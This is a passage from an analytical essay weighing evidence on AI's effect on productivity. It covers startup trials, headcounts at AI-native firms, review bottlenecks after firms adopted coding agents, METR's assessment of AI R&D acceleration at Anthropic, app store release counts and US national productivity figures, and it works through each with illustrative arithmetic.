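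The revenue figure needs more caution than the others. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the plan Kim, Kim and Koning registered on the day the programme began, lists revenue only as a secondary outcome. The main outcomes were the number of AI uses, whether the startup survived for six months after the programme, and an index of progress. The index recorded whether a startup had launched a product, found customers, earned any revenue and raised investment, but not how much it earned. Researchers name the main outcomes in advance because, when they measure many things, one of them can look good by luck. The results paper came out in March 2026, before the six months were up, so it could not report six-month survival.

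The abstract gives no margin of error for the 1.9 figure, and it could be wide because a few startups usually earn far more than the rest. If the figure compares simple averages, ten firms could account for the whole difference. For example, if revenue in the comparison group averaged $10,000, it would take only ten firms in the other group earning an extra $232,000 each. The researchers planned to cap extreme financial figures when checking that the groups were alike at the start. Capping the results in the same way would keep one or two firms from dominating them.

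The gains in revenue and investment were largest at the 90th percentile and above, where each group had only about 26 startups. This fits the argument that a few teams gain far more than the rest, but the evidence comes from a few dozen firms over a few months.

The trial is also weaker evidence about staffing than its summary suggests. The researchers report that demand for labour did not change and that demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower than in the comparison group. But the registered plan measured both by what founders expected to need, so the results do not show that the startups grew without hiring. Founders who had just spent weeks hearing how other firms manage with few resources might well expect to need less money.

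Revenue also doesn't account for what the startups spent, including on any AI usage beyond their free credits. Dropouts are another possible problem. The programme enrolled 585 startups and the results cover 515, so about 12% are missing. If struggling startups were more likely to leave one group than the other, the comparison would favour the group they left.

Even so, this is the best evidence that startups with the same AI models can get very different results from them. It also suggests that comparing firms with and without AI might show little difference because many firms that have it may not have found where it helps.

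### Smaller teams at AI-native startups

In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) studied AI-native startups, which either use AI heavily in their own work or sell products that contain it. One sample came from Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, and a larger one from PitchBook, an investment database. The AI-native startups in the Y Combinator sample had 25% fewer staff than other startups of the same age and industry. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* gives the difference in the PitchBook sample as 12%.

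The raw gap was much larger, at 69%. The average AI startup from Y Combinator had about 13 workers and the average non-AI startup had 42. Most of that gap therefore came from differences in industry and starting date. Comparing this year's AI startups with software companies founded in 2020 would greatly overstate AI's effect.

Even the 25% overstates the saving in labour, because the two groups of firms employ different kinds of staff. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that the share of senior workers is 20% higher at AI-native startups, and that their staff are especially likely to have attended elite universities. A team with 25% fewer people costs the same if each person earns a third more. The headcounts can also miss contractors who do not list the startup as their employer, because the data company Revelio Labs compiles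 them from LinkedIn profiles.

The startups had valuations similar to those of their larger peers, which Kim and Koning interpret as more value created per employee. But valuations don't measure output. If two startups each have ten employees and $1 million of revenue, and investors value the one that sells AI at 20 times revenue and the other at 10 times, the first has twice the valuation per employee with the same output.

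Something similar probably affects the PitchBook figures. HCAMag reports that valuation per employee was 76% higher at AI startups in that sample. If valuations were equal, a 12% smaller staff would raise valuation per employee by only about 14%. Valuations would have to be roughly 55% higher to reach 76%, so most of the difference seems to come from what investors paid rather than from smaller staffs.

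The study also examined which uses of AI go with a small staff. Startups that built AI into their product had about ten fewer employees than comparable firms. AI-native startups named tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot in their job advertisements about 2.6 times as often as other startups, but naming them did not predict a smaller staff after the researchers allowed for other differences.

Selling an AI product saves staff in a different way from using AI to write code. FazeShift, one of the study's examples, has ten people and sells software that sends invoices and chases payments. A conventional supplier would need clerks to do some of that work for its customers, and more clerks as it grew. FazeShift's product uses a language model instead, so the company could have stayed small even if it needed as many programmers as any other software firm. In service industries such as healthcare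 and media, AI-native startups have only about 30% as many staff as their peers.

Coding tools may still save labour. Job advertisements are a poor guide to what programmers use, since a firm that isn't hiring has no advertisements and a firm where everyone uses Cursor may not mention it. The last startups in the sample also joined Y Combinator in autumn 2024, before coding agents were common. But the study shows that a small AI company's headcount is weak evidence about AI coding tools, because its product may better explain its size.

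### Startups with work that AI can do

In a University of North Carolina study, *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021, with an average of 11 workers each. They estimated each startup's exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that generative AI could do, from the jobs its staff held just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This measure doesn't depend on whether a startup calls itself an AI company. For example, if half of a startup's staff are writers, with 60% of their tasks exposed, and half are technicians, with 10% exposed, its exposure is 35%. They then compared how startups with high and low exposure changed over the next three years.

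The main figures are for a startup where AI could do every task, compared with one where it could do none. Employment at such a startup fell by about 8%, and its contributions to projects on GitHub rose by 64%. Its chance of being in the top fifth for sales per employee rose by about 20%, which would take an ordinary startup from a 20% chance to 24%.

Few startups are close to fully exposed. The average exposure was 31%, and the same estimates imply that a startup at that level would have about 2.4% lower employment and 17% to 20% more GitHub contributions than a startup with no exposed tasks. The paper's figure for the fall in employment at a typical startup is 3.1%, because it is calculated from a median exposure of 40.5%, although the paper's summary of the data gives the median as 31%.

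Exposure is determined before the tool exists, so it can't be a result of the startup's success, which is an advantage over comparing AI users with non-users. But exposure doesn't show which startups used AI. The researchers checked this with job advertisements and found only weak confirmation. The share of ads mentioning generative AI rose just 1.4 percentage points more at fully exposed startups than at unexposed ones.

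The timing is also a little suspicious, because employment fell in the first quarter after ChatGPT's release, very soon for a firm to learn a new tool, reorganise and let people go. Investors were cutting back at about the same time. To allow for this, Gupta and colleagues compared startups within the same industry, state and quarter, and still found a fall when they left out technology industries or firms that already had venture capital. This makes the investment slump a less likely explanation, but the speed of the fall remains hard to explain.

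The output figures are less certain than the employment figures. The researchers could match only 20% of the startups to GitHub and 45% to sales records, and they describe each measure as noisy. GitHub contributions also reflect an early stage of production. The sales result is more useful, but it shows only that the startups had a greater chance of being in the top fifth, not how much more they sold.

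Fully exposed startups with a founder who had a computer science degree cut employment by about 19%, while those without a technical founder cut it by 3% to 5%. Previous experience founding companies made no clear difference. These results suggest that technical skill helps a founder replace labour with AI, although a smaller staff does not necessarily mean higher productivity.

In UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (February 2026), Elena Simintzi, one of the researchers, says startups are now "both leaner and successful". The article also says the number of active startups rose by about 7% in more exposed sectors. The April version of the paper puts that increase at only about 1%, and reports a 6% increase in the number of new startups founded each quarter.

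### The review bottleneck inside firms

The study by Chen and Stratton follows work inside firms from the first line of code to the finished feature. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

The study compares firms that adopted the tools earlier with firms that adopted them later. The researchers argue that the timing was partly accidental, because security and legal checks take much longer at some firms than at others. If firms instead bought the tools when they were about to expand, the comparison would exaggerate the gain.

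The researchers separate assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, from coding agents.

| Measure | Change after adopting assistants | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant; more than 12% ruled out |

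The last row counts entries in Jira, a program teams use to list and track work. An engineer can close a task only when the code is in use, and a larger entry covers a whole feature or project. Even at the top of the range, at most 40% of the 30% gain in code reached finished work, and the true effect could be zero.

Counting tasks would miss a gain if tasks had become bigger. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no change in the average. This check is useful but doesn't cover quality or value. The number of tasks may also be slow to reflect a gain, because managers plan work in advance and a team that finishes early might spend the time on something that nobody entered in Jira.

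Agents' extra code gets held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviewers had more changes to read and left more comments, reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Suppose a firm's reviewers can handle 100 changes a week and agents make each one take 10% longer to review. The reviewers can now handle only 91, so the firm finishes fewer changes than before, however much code its agents write. To keep up with 23% more pull requests, it would need about 35% more review time.

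Review delays can grow much faster than the reviewer's workload. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer and code changes arriving at random, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If the reviewer is busy 70% of the time, a 23% rise in changes raises that to 86% and makes the average wait about 2.7 times as long. If the reviewer were already busy at least 82% of the time, they would never catch up after the same rise.

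The study found no clear change in employment after firms adopted agents. It rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but for engineers it rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. Output did not clearly change either, so there is no sign of a large rise in labour productivity at the average firm.

The results are still compatible with large gains for some people. Chen and Stratton date adoption of the earlier interactive tools from when a firm's business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor began, not from when each programmer began using one. If only a third of the engineers use an agent and it raises their code output by 90%, the firm's total rises by 30%. The measured gain would also be smaller if some programmers already used AI through a personal account. The data end in March 2026, so they include only a few months of the agents that experienced programmers consider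 reliable.

The firms are also much larger than the teams this argument is about. The data cover about 700,000 workers, or nearly 1,000 per firm over the whole period. A team of five has little need for special software to find out what its engineers are doing. The main results are averages over all the firms, so they don't show whether smaller firms did better.

There is some reason to think that productivity gains from AI coding tools would show up first in small teams. In a team of three, the person who reviews a code change may have discussed it that morning, which could speed up the review. But a small team also has fewer reviewers, and one slow reviewer can hold up everything. This could be tested by estimating the tools' effect on finished work separately for firms with, say, fewer than 20 engineers and firms with more than 200. A much larger gain in the smaller firms would support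 the idea.

Code review may also slow firms less as tools improve, and the researchers Eastwood interviewed about individual developers expect AI to help with later stages of development. An average from early 2026 is therefore a poor forecast for 2027, but it is good evidence that buying AI agents did not quickly transform the typical software firm.

### Anthropic's rate of progress

Anthropic should be far from typical, because its staff build the tools and use them heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the company was improving its models faster. It covers one large company rather than a group of firms, but it helps show how much a firm of heavy users can gain.

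METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measure, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8.

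Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Overall, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

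Whether the pace appears to have changed also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for one jump and no lasting change of pace. The case for a faster pace is stronger when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but outsiders cannot test them.

A finished model is much closer to final output than lines of code are, so this is a more demanding test than the amount of merged code, which rose eightfold at Anthropic. The score still doesn't measure value. It covers well-specified tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the results may not apply to more complex work.

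METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train AI models was not the cause. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up much more than the models' progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument works backwards from the result:

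1. Progress depends on both training compute and better methods. If only the methods improved faster, they had to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to do four to nine times as much work.
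3. The easiest improvements go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more work over time. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

This is the bottleneck argument in reverse. If it is right, a tenfold gain for researchers can only double what the company makes. But the staff's own estimates are weak support, because programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed. The second step also depends on how much computing power the researchers had.

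Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to that step. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments, separate from what it uses for training. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone raises progress by a factor of 1.46, while doubling both doubles it. After allowing for the extra computing power, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

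The disagreement is partly about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was an indirect cause of all the progress that followed. But the extra computing power still counts as an input when measuring productivity.

Readers can't choose between Cotra's account and Tadepalli's from the published evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. The redacted material included estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to decide between the two accounts. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and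 safety.

METR's independence makes its judgement more credible than a company's own claim. It took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free model usage. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public. Faster progress could appeal to investors, but Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down at the time.

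METR also compares Anthropic only with its own past, not with a similar company that did the same research without AI, so an unusually slow period before October 2025 would make the later speedup look larger than it was. The assessment is fairly good evidence that a firm of heavy AI users can gain a lot, and probably more than the average firm in the Jellyfish data. It is not evidence about small teams, because Anthropic has a large staff and enormous computing power.

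### Young firms and established ones

Young firms seem to have gained more from AI so far, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Startups in the trial nearly doubled their revenue after learning where to use AI, while the mostly larger firms in the Jellyfish data finished at most 12% more work after adopting agents. The trial measured revenue rather than work finished, and it compared two groups that both had AI. Revenue is also easier to double when a firm has few customers, since a startup with one customer needs only one more, while an established firm with 10,000 would need another 10,000.

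Gupta and colleagues make the most direct comparison, using LinkedIn data on 464,877 US firms. High exposure to generative AI was associated with a fall in employment of about 12% among firms up to five years old, and about 3% among firms at least 25 years old with more than 1,000 workers. Among smaller firms at least 25 years old, it was associated with a slight rise in employment. Young firms therefore seem to have changed their staffing more, but the comparison doesn't include output, and young firms also hire and fire more readily for other reasons.

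McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used census data from 2017 and 2021 to study American manufacturers, and found that industrial AI, an earlier kind of AI, reduced productivity at first and raised it only later. The early losses fell mainly on older firms. This supports the idea that established firms find it harder to reorganise, but a factory that installs AI on its production line has to change more than a software firm that buys a subscription.

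*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large companies that had adopted AI more deeply did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. This is weak evidence against a productivity gain, because less productive companies may have been keener to try AI, and most of the period came before coding agents. The comparison includes almost no young firms, so it can't show whether they did any better.

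Young firms probably adapt faster, but nobody has shown that coding agents raise their productivity more than that of established firms. A study could test this by measuring value added per hour at young and established firms, with and without the same agents, over the same months. If agents multiplied value added per hour by 1.8 at young firms and by 1.2 at established ones, the effect of age would be the ratio of the two, or 1.5.

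Team size would need a separate comparison, since a five-year-old company can have 2,000 employees and a 30-year-old one can have six. Measuring a difference between two gains also takes more firms than measuring one gain. By the formula used earlier for a trial of whole teams, detecting a twofold difference would take about 264 firms instead of 66. Such a study is feasible, since the trial of 515 startups was larger, but its organisers would also have to recruit established firms and persuade half of all participants to work without agents.

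## Checking software counts and national statistics

Studies of firms take years and rely on data that companies rarely publish, but anyone can look up roughly how many new apps come out each month. If AI had made many developers ten times as productive, these totals should have risen sharply. In September 2025, the programmer Mike Judge looked for such a rise and found none. In *Where's the Shovelware?* (Judge, 2025), he asked why so many supposedly super-productive developers had not released masses of shovelware, which is low-quality software produced in bulk. By then, he wrote, there should have been "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the main online shop for computer games.

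Judge had been an early fan of the tools and thought they made him about 25% faster. He began to doubt this after reading about METR's first trial, in which programmers badly misjudged their own speed. He then compared his tasks with and without AI. The median task took 21% longer with AI, but this could have been chance, and he calculated that he would need another four months of data to learn whether AI helped him. He could already rule out a doubling of his speed, because a gain that large would have been obvious.

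His charts of new software releases were flat at best, with no visible change when AI coding tools became popular. He concluded that nobody was releasing more software than before, and told developers who found the tools clumsy to trust their instincts.

A flat total of new apps is good evidence against large, widespread gains. Suppose 100 developers each release one app a year, and 20 of them become ten times as productive. If they turn all their extra work into new apps, the total rises from 100 to 280. If only a tenth of the extra work becomes new apps, the total still rises to 118, which should be visible on a chart. But most professional programmers improve existing products, and they could become much faster without releasing any new apps.

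Justin Searls, another programmer, replied in *I've got your shovelware right here* that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just as the tools were becoming useful. He also thought few people were using them properly. One manager had told him that a team with an unlimited budget for Anthropic's models had not used its account at all in August.

Searls also argued that one developer finishing one project unusually fast is enough to show what AI can do, whatever the totals are. His example was a small program that took him about three hours at the computer and that he thought would have taken weeks by hand. This supports only the most modest claim, that a person can now do something new, and it depends on his own guess of the time by hand. He also said he would never have bothered to build the program without AI, so the time saved overstates what he gained.

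His objection about dates was easier to test, because if he was right, the totals should soon have started to rise.

### App stores since 2025

The number of new apps on Apple's App Store fell by 46% between 2016 and 2024, then grew by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000, according to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*. Sellers (2026) reports in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* that about 560,000 more arrived in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the same months of 2025. At that pace, 2026 would easily beat the record of 890,000, which TechSpot (2026) dates to 2016.

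These figures are estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and its rivals' counts differ. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) gives 557,000 new apps for 2025 and about a million for 2016. Its 2025 figure may be lower than Sensor Tower's because it was published on 5 December, before the year ended, but that can't explain the gap for 2016. Because of that gap, a 2026 total of 1.12 million would beat the 2016 record by 26% on Sensor Tower's figures but by only 12% on Appfigures'.

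The timing fits Searls's explanation. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) reports that app releases in the first quarter of 2026 were up 60% on a year earlier, continuing a surge that began around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Judge was probably right about the early tools, since the number of new apps kept falling for years while programmers had only autocomplete and chatbots, but he was wrong to expect the totals to stay flat.

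AI may not be the only cause, however. Appfigures also mentions better ways of making money from apps and promoting them on social media. Developers released about as many apps in 2016 without AI, so a high number of releases does not by itself show that developers are unusually productive.

The count also leaves out how many people made the apps. TechSpot reports that experienced developers drove the boom of 2016, while people with little or no coding experience are driving this one with tools such as Replit and Bolt.new. Letting a nurse or a teacher build an app is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that existing teams have become more productive.

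In early 2026, new apps arrived about 2.4 times as fast as in 2024. This increase could come from the same number of makers, with about 16% of them working ten times as fast, or from 140% more makers working no faster than before. Dividing the number of apps by the number of active makers would help distinguish these explanations, but it would still count a weekend project the same as a year's work.

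Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, reports that downloads rose by 2% in the first half of the year. This fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that new apps multiplied without more usage. But if the 2% covers the whole store, most of the downloads counted are of older apps. If new apps used to account for 5% of all downloads, a 40% rise in downloads of new apps would raise the total by only 2%, assuming nothing else changed.

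### Other places to count

Another early sign came from Hacker News, a forum where programmers present their projects in posts labelled "Show HN". *The shovelware cometh* (Santo, 2026) reports that the number of these posts per month more than doubled in a year. Santo, who had found Judge's question compelling in September 2025, took the increase as a sign that a flood of new software was starting. He thinks the figures understate the growth because many people promote their work without the label. But the figures cover only announcements, so a weekend project counts as much as one that took a year.

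Judge's own example, Steam, is a poor test. In *We should be seeing 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, Paf (2025) doubted that anyone would notice more bad games among so many. Another reader replied that Steam now accepts almost anything legal that won't cause a scandal. A game also needs art, music and level design, so faster coding may not produce many more finished games. The number of new games that reach, say, 500 player reviews within six months would be more useful than the number released, though it would still depend on how many games players have time for as well as how many good ones developers can make.

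Package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, host code that programmers build into their own software. Publishing to them is free and can be scripted, so one person with an agent could add thousands of packages that nobody wants. But registries also record which packages rely on which others, so a researcher could count the new packages that at least ten unrelated projects use after a year. That count would be much harder to inflate. However, the count for packages published in late 2026 would not be ready until late 2027.

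GitHub has the broadest totals, but they include homework, abandoned experiments and copies of other people's projects, and an agent can create a repository in seconds. Rising totals are good evidence that people are using agents, but poor evidence of finished work. Researchers outside GitHub also can't see what happens in most companies' private code. GitHub's data are more useful for following the same developers over time, as Demirer and colleagues did.

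None of these counts includes software that people make only for themselves. A shop owner might use an agent to write a stock-checking program that saves five hours a week, but never publish it. If such programs are common, counts of published software underestimate what AI has added. The benefits should still appear in the shop's productivity and, if enough shops did the same, in national figures.

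### Solow's remark and the electric motor

New technology has been slow to appear in national figures before. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Businesses had spent heavily on computers for years while productivity growth stayed low. Growth eventually rose to about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026), and then faded.

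The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in 1990 by comparing computers with electric motors. Power stations opened in American cities in the 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. They took about two more decades to reach half.

In steam-powered factories, machines had to be within reach of the shafts and belts from the central engine, and the whole system had to turn even when only one machine was in use. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so little else changed. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work required, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest.

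This was slow partly because owners had little reason to abandon factories that still worked, and partly because architects and managers needed time to learn the new designs. A software company doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out, so it might reorganise around AI much faster. But it could still be slowed by customers who depend on the old product, or by a long approval process that nobody wants to be the first to shorten.

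### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have a related explanation, the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a new technology, a firm has to train its staff and reorganize their work. Statisticians count the hours spent on this as an input, but they mostly don't count the resulting skills and methods as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, even if the investment is good. Later those skills and methods help produce goods that statisticians do count, and measured productivity rises.

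In a hypothetical firm with ten staff, two people spend the whole second year redesigning the firm's work around AI. The new methods are worth $400,000, the value of the output the firm gave up to develop them. They lose $200,000 of that value in the third year as they go out of date.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added, as measured | $2,000,000 | $1,600,000 | $2,600,000 |
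| Hours worked | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Measured value added per hour | $100 | $80 | $130 |
| Value added per hour, counting the new methods | $100 | $100 | $120 |

In the second year the firm looks 20% less productive, but only because it has switched from making things for customers to improving itself. Measured productivity then rises 63% from the second year to the third, when the true gain is 20%. The J-curve can therefore make a technology look worse at first, and better later, than it really is.

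The former White House economist Jason Furman thinks some American firms are in the downward part of the curve. He told Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service, that some firms have assigned many people to work out how to use AI, without results so far, that most have not really started, and that perhaps 10% have learned to use it and become much more productive. If all firms were the same size, and that 10% became 20% more productive while another 20% became 5% less productive, the average gain would be only 1%.

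People can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing figure, because a technology that will never raise productivity also starts with investment and no benefits. The explanation is more convincing where separate evidence shows the investment, such as hours spent on training, and where early adopters have already begun to recover, as McElheran and colleagues found among manufacturers using an older kind of AI.

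*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (National Academies, 2025) describes a minimal effect on national productivity as normal at that point, because adoption was still fairly low. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas, economists who are very optimistic about AI's abilities, predict that it will affect growth with "long and variable lags". They think growth of 4% to 5% a year is a reasonable guess for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, well below the double-digit growth that many people in the AI industry predict.

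### The latest US figures

On 5 November 2026, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first official estimate of growth in output per hour at American businesses outside farming, which was 3.6%. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the estimate to 4.9%, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. Most of the revision came from a higher estimate of output. All quarterly figures here are annual rates.

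Productivity grew by 2.4% over the whole year to that quarter. The other three quarters must have averaged only about 1.6%, so the 4.9% is a poor guide to the trend. Since the end of 2019, growth has averaged 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947.

The gains were also uneven. Output per hour rose by 5% over the year in corporations outside finance but fell by 0.1% in manufacturing, so people could choose a figure to argue for or against an AI boom.

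The third quarter of 2025 shows why it is worth waiting for revisions to these figures. In January, Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) reported growth of 4.9% for that quarter "as businesses invested heavily in artificial intelligence". Three weeks later, Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* (2026) reported an unchanged second estimate but advised caution because quarterly figures often swing widely. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the figure to 5.2%. The bureau now describes 4.9% as the highest rate since 2020, so it must have since cut the third-quarter figure to below 4.9%.

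### Economists on AI's share

Brynjolfsson is the best-known optimist. He has a $400 bet with the economist Robert Gordon on productivity growth this decade. According to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), he considers the bet more a matter of reputation than money. He wins if growth averages more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. Growth has averaged 2.3% for nearly seven years, so he needs only about 0.8% a year from now on. But winning would not show that AI was responsible, because the faster growth began before most firms had used it.

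Furman estimates that AI has added about half a percentage point in total to the level of productivity since 2019. By his figures, productivity rose by about 14% in that time, so AI accounts for less than a twentieth of the rise. He expects AI to contribute more in future, and thinks annual growth could rise from about 1.5% to 2.5%.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, sees no AI effect in the national figures, though he accepts that productivity has risen in some fields. He told Yicai in July that the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 had not come from total factor productivity (output per unit of combined inputs), which he calculated had fallen in 2026. He spoke before the strong third quarter, which might change the result.

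Frey makes a similar argument with a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that is meant to remove the effect of people and machines being worked harder. By the usual measure, a waiter who serves 8 tables on a quiet evening and 12 on a busy one is 50% more productive on the busy evening, although nothing about the restaurant has improved. With this effect removed, output per hour grew by only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. Economists can't directly observe how hard people are working, so the adjusted figures are less certain than the raw ones.

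*America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that investment and heavier use of equipment and labour explain much of the recent improvement in productivity. Four Federal Reserve economists, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it covers only about half a year in which coding agents were reliable. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects eventually.

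Goldman Sachs reached a similar result in March, finding no link between AI and productivity across the economy but gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Imas suggests that such gaps arise partly because participants in experiments often get instructions and training, while ordinary employees may have to work out for themselves what the tool is good for.

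The best evidence of an AI effect comes from one sector, information, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker there grew 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. Output per worker in the sector always grows fast, but this was about six percentage points above its average growth since 2010.

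Those six points might partly reflect coding tools, since the sector employs many programmers. But the sector also includes data centres, where firms have been installing a lot of new equipment with few extra staff. A company that doubles its servers and rents them all out will report far more output per worker, even if its programmers work as before. Separate figures for software publishers and data centres would help show whether coding tools or new equipment was responsible.

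### What 6,000 executives reported

For a working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026, economists surveyed about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI Made Experienced Developers 19% Slower. They Still Think It Helped* reports that roughly 90% also said AI had had no measurable effect on either employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

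This is strong evidence that most firms had not been transformed. Executives would probably have noticed if their companies were producing twice as much with the same staff. It is much weaker evidence about small gains, because few companies measure output per hour well enough to detect a 3% rise, let alone identify its cause.

The survey is also consistent with large gains at a few firms. If the remaining 10% of firms had become 20% more productive, and all firms were the same size, the average gain would be 2%. A large firm with one exceptionally productive team of five would probably be among the 90%, because its chief executive would see no difference in the company's results. The three years also ended just as coding agents were becoming reliable.

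The executives' limited use of AI helps explain the main finding. A quarter of them did not use AI at work, and the rest used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubles someone's speed for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, they get 41.5 hours' work done, a gain of less than 4%. Programmers may use AI far more than executives do, so these figures are weak evidence of what a software team could gain.

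### How large a change would have to be

Even a dramatic change among a few programmers would be hard to find in national figures. Suppose software developers account for 2.5% of national output, and 1% of them become ten times as productive. Each of those developers adds nine times their old output, so national output rises by:

2.5% × 1% × 9 = 0.225%

The 2.5% is an assumption. The nearest official figure is the information sector's share of employment, which FRED Blog puts at 1.8%. This is an imperfect substitute because the sector includes broadcasters and telephone engineers but excludes programmers who work for banks or shops. It also measures workers rather than output, and FRED Blog's data for early 2024 imply output of about $585,000 per worker in the sector, compared with $143,000 in the whole economy. That would make the sector's share of output about 7.3%. This is probably too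 high, because the data are in inflation-adjusted dollars, which give extra weight to sectors whose prices have risen slowly.

| Assumed share of output | Rise in national output |
|---|---|
| 1.8% (the sector's share of workers) | 0.16% |
| 2.5% (the original assumption) | 0.23% |
| 7.3% (the whole sector's output) | 0.66% |

The last row is a very generous estimate, since it includes everything the information sector produces as developers' work. All three estimates also depend on the extra software selling at the old prices. If only a fifth of the extra work reached customers, the rise in the first row would be about 0.03%.

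The rise also happens only once, so if it took three years, the 0.16% would add about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing after that.

Ordinary revisions to productivity statistics are larger than the whole effect of the tenfold developers. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was revised from 3.6% to 4.9%. Because these are annual rates, the revision raised the estimated level of productivity by about 0.3%, which is about twice the effect. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mainly because it revised its figures for hours worked. Over six years that adds up to roughly 1.2%, or more than seven times the effect.

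Normal swings between quarters would also hide it. Growth was 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, on the figures Frey used, and 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026. That gap amounts to about 0.75% of one quarter's output.

Suppose, for illustration, that annual national productivity growth normally varies around its trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A rise of two points in one year would then stand out. With the 1.8% share, about 12% of developers would have to become ten times as productive within that year to produce a rise that large. If the change took three years, the figure would be about 21%, because random variation would have more time to build up.

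National figures are more sensitive to modest gains shared by many people than to large gains by a few. If every developer became 30% more productive, output would rise by 0.54%, more than three times as much as if 1% of them became ten times as productive.

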